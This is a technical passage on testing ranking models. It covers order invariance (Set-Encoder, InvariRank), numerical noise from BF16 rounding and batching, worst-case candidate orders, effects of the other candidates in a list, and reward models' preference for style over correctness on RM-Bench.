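The loss in nDCG@10 ranged from 2% for Mistral on MovieLens to 10% for Mistral on Books. Both versions were far better than the untrained Llama model, which had an nDCG@10 of 0.238 on MovieLens.

The mask seems to cause nearly all of the loss. In the separate tests, nDCG@5 fell by 0.038 with the mask alone and by 0.042 with both changes. This fits the paper's explanation that isolating the candidates discards useful comparisons between them. However, a ranker can be invariant without isolating its candidates, so invariance does not require losing those comparisons.

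### Set-Encoder: exchanging information without order

SetRank compares candidates without regard to their order, but it takes only numerical features as input. *Set-Encoder* (Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a reranker for text.

Set-Encoder gives each passage its own sequence, which also contains the query and a special interaction token. Position numbers restart in each sequence, so every interaction token has the same number. With no causal mask, a passage's tokens attend to each other in both directions and to the interaction tokens of all the other passages. As in SetRank, reordering the passages only reorders the terms of the attention sums, so every passage keeps its score. Unlike in InvariRank, the other passages can still affect that score.

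Each passage shares only one token's vectors with the others in each layer, so the exchange requires little extra computation. The larger Set-Encoder, with 330 million parameters, took 0.219 seconds to rerank 100 passages, compared with 0.215 seconds for MonoELECTRA, a pointwise model that is essentially Set-Encoder without the exchange.

On ordinary web searches, the exchange brought no clear benefit. With candidates from a neural first-stage system, Set-Encoder's nDCG@10 was 0.789 on the TREC Deep Learning 2019 queries and 0.790 on the 2020 queries. MonoELECTRA scored 0.765 and 0.799. Schlatt and colleagues point out that annotators judged each passage separately and that nDCG@10 does not penalise duplicates, so a model could do well without comparing passages.

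They then trained the models to rank for novelty as well as relevance. The measure was a version of nDCG@10 in which only the first passage from each group of near-duplicates earns substantial credit:

| Model trained for novelty | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| MonoELECTRA (pointwise) | 0.785 | 0.753 |
| Set-Encoder | 0.779 | 0.743 |
| Set-Encoder, first trained to detect duplicates | 0.821 | 0.803 |

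Set-Encoder beat the pointwise model only when it was first trained to find a duplicated passage, so an architecture that allows comparisons does not ensure that the model learns to make them. Its gains over monoELECTRA, 0.036 and 0.050, were not statistically significant, perhaps because each year has only about 50 queries.

The design's history supports the same point. In an earlier version of the paper, Schlatt and colleagues had the model exchange information through the token it also uses to compute the relevance score, and reported better results than without the exchange. When they later tested this variant on duplicates, it could not learn to detect them, so the exchange probably did not cause the earlier improvement.

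An equivariant scorer must give identical passages equal scores. Swapping the passages leaves the input unchanged, so their scores must stay the same, but equivariance also requires those scores to trade places. Both can hold only if the scores are equal. The scorer can use small differences to separate near-duplicates, but it cannot rank one exact copy high and the other low, so a program has to remove exact copies in another step.

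Schlatt and colleagues also tested the effect of input order, with the passages in keyword-search order, in random order, from best to worst, and from worst to best. Set-Encoder's nDCG@10 was the same for all four orders, while a GPT-4o reranker's fell substantially when the worst passages came first. A ranking can change without changing nDCG@10, so Set-Encoder's design is stronger evidence of its invariance than these scores.

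### Why tau is 0.988 instead of 1

In exact arithmetic, InvariRank's formula also implies perfect agreement (a tau of 1) unless scores tie, but the measured values were between 0.983 and 0.994. Bito and colleagues do not explain the gap. Rounding is a likely cause, because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In the 16-bit format BF16, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

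The software that runs a language model splits its long sums into blocks. Even if the mask and position numbers work perfectly, moving a candidate within the prompt may put its terms in different blocks, which can slightly change its score.

Such changes usually don't affect a ranking, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper on variation in language-model output, notes that they matter when two options have almost equal probability. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, with a different hardware or batch setting, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

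A rough calculation suggests that rounding could explain InvariRank's result. A tau of 0.988 means that about 0.6% of pairs swap. If the scores are spread evenly across a range R, and the gap between two films changes by d on average when the input order changes, then about d/R of the pairs swap. An average change of only 0.6% of the range would therefore be enough to produce this tau. If the scores were BF16 numbers between −4 and −2, one rounding step would be 1/64, or 0.8% of that range.

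Exact ties could also contribute. That range contains 128 steps, so about 0.8% of pairs would tie. If the sort kept tied films in input order, half of the tied pairs would swap between two random orders.

A small fault in the code could produce the same tau. A language model predicts each token from its state at the previous token. If the average log-probability includes the marker that opens a candidate, the model predicts that marker from the end of the previous candidate, so one term of the score still depends on that previous candidate. The experiment also limited prompts to 4,096 tokens, which would affect whichever candidates came last if a prompt exceeded the limit.

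Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic would help distinguish these explanations, because it would shrink rounding errors but would not fix a fault in the code. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On one set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The BF16 figure is large because the model wrote long answers, in which one changed word can alter everything that follows. InvariRank generates no text, so rounding should affect it much less.

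### Repeating one fixed order

Repeated runs of one fixed order give a baseline for this noise, but only if they include whatever varies when the system is in use. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server may batch a prompt with other users' requests, and that the batch size changes how the software splits its sums. According to a Thinking Machines Lab post quoted by Willison (2025), such changes in load are the main reason language-model services return different results for the same prompt.

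Repeated runs on a private machine with a constant batch size may give identical results. The tester could then conclude that there is no numerical noise, even though a new candidate order would still regroup the sums. Varying the batch size while keeping the order fixed gives a more realistic baseline.

Frohmann and colleagues ran this control on the scorer they had trained with the consistency penalty, and measured how far the retained sets overlapped:

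| What changed between runs | Candidates per prompt | Set overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Batching only | 1 | 0.980 |
| Batching only | 20 | 0.985 |
| Candidate order | 20 | 0.835 |

Even with one candidate per prompt, the retained sets differed slightly, which a tester without this baseline could mistake for a permutation violation.

Reordering the candidates lowered the overlap by 0.165 from a perfect 1, and batching alone lowered it by 0.015. The difference, about 0.150, is a rough estimate of the effect of candidate order. Frohmann and colleagues caution that the two losses do not simply add up, because reordering also changes how the software batches the prompts.

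Subtraction is more accurate for the scores themselves. If the effects of order and noise are independent, the average squared difference between a candidate's scores in two runs is

- 2 × noise variance when the order stays the same, and
- 2 × order variance + 2 × noise variance when it changes.

If the average squared difference is 0.0008 between repeats and 0.0050 between orders, the variance due to order is (0.0050 − 0.0008)/2 = 0.0021.

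The baseline can be much larger for a commercial service. In the three-query check described earlier, Frohmann and colleagues repeated the same order and measured a tau-PSI of 0.023 for GPT-5.4. In the main experiment, where they changed the order, it was 0.118. Noise may therefore account for about a fifth of the model's apparent order dependence.

Bito and colleagues don't report how much InvariRank's rankings vary when the candidate order stays fixed. If repeated runs on one order under realistic batching also had a tau of 0.988, there would be no sign that candidate order affected the ranking. If those runs had a tau of 0.999, reordering would be adding variation, and the tester would need to check the code and the effect of moving tokens between blocks.

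### What the design guarantees and what a test can add

A proof of invariance covers every candidate order, including those a test doesn't sample. But the proof applies only to the formula, while a test also covers the code, the number format and the hardware.

Frohmann and colleagues added PINE, a published change to the attention mechanism that aims to eliminate position bias, to their untrained Qwen3-4B scorer. On one search collection, the scorer became both less accurate (nDCG@10 fell by 0.122) and more sensitive to order (tau-PSI rose by 0.114). With one document per prompt, the modified scorer performed as well as the original model, so they attributed the failure to attention across documents. PINE may still work with other ways of obtaining scores, but a developer who relied on its design would not have known that it failed with this one.

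## Errors that remain when candidate order has no effect

A scorer can ignore candidate order perfectly, in its formula and in its running code, and still rank badly. These three scorers would pass any reordering test with a Kendall's tau of 1:

- A hash scorer turns each candidate's name into a number with a hash function, which scrambles text into a value that looks random but is always the same for the same text.
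- A reversed scorer takes the scores of a perfect ranker and puts a minus sign in front of them.
- A constant scorer gives every candidate 0.5 and breaks ties by identifier.

Suppose a query has 100 candidates and only one is relevant. A perfect ranker has an nDCG@10 of 1. The reversed scorer puts the relevant candidate last and gets 0. The hash scorer puts it in an arbitrary place, so its nDCG@10 averages about 0.045 over many queries, the same as random shuffling. The constant scorer does no better unless the identifiers happen to be related to relevance.

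If f is equivariant, so is −f, because changing the sign of every score does not change which candidate each score belongs to. Every scorer that passes the test therefore has a reversed version that also passes, and if one ranks well, the other ranks badly. In the order-residual notation f = μ + δ, the test measures only δ. Invariance rules out errors caused by candidate order, but μ can still be any function of the candidates, including one unrelated to relevance.

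### Errors that stay the same in every order

Trained scorers, like hash scorers, can make errors that reordering cannot reveal. Zhang and colleagues measured some of these errors in film recommendation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to rank lists of 25 MovieLens films. Films that the user later rated had positive relevance labels, and films with no recorded later interaction were labeled 0. They sampled one film labeled 0 from each of 300 lists and recorded its rank under 50 random candidate orders.

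They compared this model with a version based on InvariRank, a pointwise scorer, and a T5 encoder, which reads the list in both directions but still receives positions. In the table, "ever in top five" is the share of sampled films that reached the top five in at least one order. The last column counts only those whose average rank was outside it:

| Scorer | nDCG@10 | Average tau | Ever in top five | In top five only at best |
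|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, ordinary attention | 0.829 | 0.845 | 27.3% | 12.0% |
| T5 encoder | 0.876 | 0.913 | 19.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3B, invariant version | 0.784 | 0.992 | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Pointwise scorer | 0.763 | 1.000 | 15.7% | 0.0% |

The pointwise scorer had a perfect tau, yet it put 15.7% of the sampled films in the top five in every order. For the ordinary Llama model, subtracting the last column from the one before it leaves 15.3% of films that were in the top five on average. Removing order dependence therefore removed the films that only certain orders had brought in, but the share that the model ranked highly because of their content stayed about the same.

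Not all of these placements are errors. If a list contains only one relevant film, even a perfect ranker has to put four of the 24 films with label 0 (16.7%) in the top five. If three films are relevant, the share falls to 9.1%. Zhang and colleagues also caution that label 0 does not prove a film was irrelevant, since the user may never have come across it. The pointwise scorer's nDCG@10 of 0.763 is clearer evidence of a fault, because a ranking that matched the labels would score 1.

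### Average stability and the worst order

The ordinary Llama model's average tau of 0.845 means that, on average, it ranks about 23 of the 300 film pairs differently when given the candidates in two different orders. Of the sampled films, which normally ranked outside the top five, 12% entered it under the most favourable of the 50 orders, which makes that order a bad one for a user who wants relevant films.

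An average can hide such cases because they are rare. Suppose that a film normally ranks 12th, but that one order in 50 lifts it to fifth place and changes nothing else. The move swaps seven of the 300 pairs, so tau between a normal ranking and an unusual one is 0.953. Most pairs of orders include no unusual ranking, which brings the average tau to 0.998. Yet in a sample of 50 random orders, the chance that at least one lifts the film is

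1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The measured share of affected films also depends on how many orders the tester tries. It was 2.3% with one order, 6.7% with five, 9.0% with ten and 12.0% with 50. Fifty is a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so 12.0% is a lower bound on the share of films that some order would bring into the top five.

Average tau is still useful for comparing scorers. Across eight models and three datasets, its correlation with the share of affected films was −0.974, or −0.776 after adjusting for the dataset. On Amazon Books, where the same Llama model's tau was 0.563, the share was 48.0%. But among the eight models on MovieLens alone, the correlation was −0.541 and not statistically significant. A low tau is therefore a good sign of large worst-case effects, but these effects can't be ruled out when tau is fairly high.

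Some remedies barely changed the worst case. Zhang and colleagues tried five prompts that told the model to ignore candidate order, and the share stayed between 12.0% and 13.0%. Training on shuffled lists reduced it only to 11.7%, although Frohmann and colleagues had found that similar training considerably improved average stability in their search experiments. Penalizing disagreement between orders reduced the share to 0.7% but lowered nDCG@10 from 0.829 to 0.777.

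Ranking quality can also be well below average for some candidate orders. Frohmann and colleagues compared the average nDCG@10 over ten random orders with the lowest of the ten, across 11 base models and 18 search collections. For models trained on one order, the average was 0.461 and the lowest value was 0.374. With the consistency penalty, the average was 0.477 and the lowest value was 0.430. The penalty raised the lowest value more than the average, so a developer who compared only the averages would have underestimated its benefit.

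### How a third candidate can reverse two others

An equivariant scorer has no worst order, but its scores can still depend on which other candidates are present. Consider a shop that ranks laptops by battery life and customer rating. It rescales each feature so that the lowest value in the list becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then computes

score = 0.6 × rescaled battery life + 0.4 × rescaled rating.

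| Laptop | Battery life | Rating | Score in {A, B} | Score in {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 hours | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 6 hours | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 2 hours | 3 | n/a | 0 |

When the list contains only laptops A and B, A ranks above B. Adding C, which has a shorter battery life than B, raises B's rescaled battery value from 0 to 0.67 and moves B above A. C ranks last.

The lowest and highest values do not depend on the order of the laptops, so the scorer is equivariant. It returns AB for both orders of the two laptops and BAC for all six orders of the three, so a reordering test on either list would give a tau of 1. To find that A and B switch places, a tester has to add or remove C and compare A with B again. A pointwise scorer cannot produce this reversal because it scores each laptop separately.

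### Passages judged in changing company

Language models show the same kind of dependence when they judge passages. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for the ecological role of sea otters in kelp forests. One passage explains that otters protect kelp by controlling sea urchins. Another describes how urchins destroy kelp when nothing preys on them, but does not mention otters. The second passage is clearly relevant when read beside the first, but a model may overlook the connection and reject it when it appears beside a passage about seals and whales.

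To measure such effects, Huang and colleagues used BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning. For each query, they put one relevant document into 30 prompts and recorded whether a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model judged it relevant. The table gives the variance of these yes-or-no verdicts, averaged over queries:

| What changed between prompts | 2 documents per prompt | 10 documents per prompt |
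|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Order | 0.076 | 0.103 |
| Order and companions | 0.083 | 0.113 |

The first row is nonzero because the model generated its verdicts with random sampling. With ten documents, shuffling them added 0.041, or 36% of the total variance, and changing the companions added another 0.010, or about 9%. A design that removed the effect of order would still leave the effect of companions. Huang and colleagues treat these shares as rough estimates because the sources of variation are not fully independent.

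One tested remedy averages over a document's companions (the other documents in its group) as well as their order. The program draws 100 random groups of ten documents and ranks each document by how often the model judged it relevant. This gave an nDCG@10 of 0.287 on BRIGHT and 0.421 on BEIR, compared with 0.256 and 0.408 for a method that sorts the documents through small fixed comparisons. How much of the gain comes from varying the companions is unclear, because the same averaging also reduces the effects of order and random sampling.

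### Replacing one document in a hundred

In use, the candidate set changes whenever someone adds a document to the collection or deletes one. Frohmann and colleagues imitated this by removing one random document from each list of 100 and adding the next document from the first-stage search at the end. They kept the others in the same sequence and compared the rankings of the 99 documents that both lists shared:

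| Scorer | Pairs that swap | Queries with a changed top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 74.6% |
| Trained on one order | 9.9% | 65.0% |
| Trained on averaged labels | 6.3% | 51.5% |
| Consistency penalty (OC-SFT) | 3.1% | 36.3% |

Replacing a single document changed about 480 of the 4,851 shared pairs under the scorer trained on one order and about 150 under OC-SFT, even though OC-SFT's training penalised disagreement only between different orders of the same candidates. Average nDCG@10 changed by no more than 0.001 for any of the four scorers, so ordinary evaluation would have missed the difference.

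However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of companions. When a document leaves the list, every later document moves up one slot, and the first document in each later prompt moves into the previous prompt. Some of the swaps may therefore come from changed positions. Putting the new document in the empty slot would keep the other positions fixed. This precaution is unnecessary for a scorer such as SetRank that reads all its candidates as one set. With such a scorer, any swap among the remaining documents must come from the change of companions.

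### When companions should affect the score

A candidate's score should sometimes depend on the other candidates in the list. A ranker needs this dependence to avoid repetition, as with the two jaguar pages about the animal. Huang and colleagues name two other cases: questions whose answer combines several documents, and citation searches, where one document can be relevant only because of another.

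For other tasks, the influence is harder to defend. Whether a document passes a legal search's cutoff should not depend on which unrelated documents the first-stage search happened to find. In the laptop example, adding C to the list does not improve B's battery. C may provide information about normal battery lives, but a shop that wants such a comparison could use the range across its whole catalogue, which doesn't change between searches.

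Before changing the other candidates in a list, a tester has to decide which changes should affect the ranking. Replacing an unrelated page should leave the order of the others unchanged. If the ranker is meant to avoid repetition, adding a near-duplicate of the top page should push one of the two down. In that case, a scorer that doesn't respond to the duplicate is at fault, even though its scores are stable.

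### Style and correctness in reward models

Pointwise scorers avoid both order and companion effects, but they can still reward the wrong features of a candidate. Reward models are a well-studied example. Most of them score one response at a time. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, gave one such model three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition:

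- The correct explanation scored 4.48.
- The same text with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it wrong, scored 4.47.
- A longer version of the wrong explanation scored 4.66.

The model gives these scores in any order, so the longer wrong answer always wins.

RM-Bench tests this with 1,327 prompts from chat, mathematics, coding and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, and each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response is more elaborate in the three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in the three "hard" ones.

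The margin model of language-model judges also describes these comparisons if a style bonus replaces the bonus for the first slot. Let m be the correct response's lead based on content, and s the bonus for a more elaborate style. The correct response then leads by m + s in an easy comparison, m in a normal one and m − s in a hard one. In the example, m is 0.01 and s is 0.19, so the correct explanation trails the longer wrong one by 0.18. Unlike the first-slot bonus, the style bonus stays with the response when the order changes, so averaging over both orders does not remove it.

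If s were the same for every pair, easy accuracy minus hard accuracy would equal the share of pairs with |m| < s. A verdict flips under the same condition when s is the effect of position instead of style. The gap is therefore a rough measure of how often style determines the winner.

In 2024, the model with the best overall result, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the hard comparisons. Its gap between easy and hard accuracy was 42.4 points. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, report more recent results, which make up the other rows of the table:

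| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B parameters | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| The same model, 40M-pair version | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, standard training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |
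| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 17.0 |

The best current models have nearly closed the gap, so scoring responses separately does not inevitably produce a preference for style. But a 9-billion-parameter model trained on a standard public dataset still did worse on hard comparisons than the leading model of 2024. The training data is a likely cause. In open datasets of human preferences, people prefer the longer response 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models exaggerate this tendency. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million, a selection few other teams have the resources to make.

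Wang and colleagues therefore kept the same dataset for the Gemma model and changed only the weight of each pair in training. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, but easy accuracy fell by 14.0. The overall average fell only from 66.9% to 66.4%, so reporting it alone would have hidden both changes.

Many published results give only that average. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists 92.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Llama and 75.4% for the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. A reward model trained as a baseline in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) averaged 75.7%. These figures show that size alone does not solve the problem and that many recent models are far behind the best. Readers cannot tell from the averages how much of the difference comes from style.

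A reward model's preference for style can carry over to a chatbot trained on its scores. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the resulting chatbots. When the reward model was more accurate on hard chat comparisons, the chatbot's results depended less on length and formatting. Four models are too few to establish how strong the relationship is.

### Matching tests to faults

Each of these faults needs its own test, because a scorer can pass one test and fail another. The hash scorer gives a candidate the same score when the other candidates change, when someone rewrites the candidate's text without changing its name, and when the candidates are reordered, so only relevance labels expose its fault. Relevance labels can miss other faults, since the scorers in the document-replacement experiment kept the same average nDCG@10 while their top tens changed.

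| Fault | Example | Test that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking does not follow relevance | Hash, reversed and constant scorers | Compare the ranking with relevance labels |
| Rare orders have a large effect | Llama-3B on films, with an average tau of 0.845 | Search many orders for the worst result, and report how many |
| Candidates that should not matter change the order of others | Laptops A and B, reversed by C | Add, remove or replace companions while keeping the other positions fixed |
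| Style outweighs correctness | Reward models on RM-Bench's hard comparisons | Rewrite responses in another style without changing their content |
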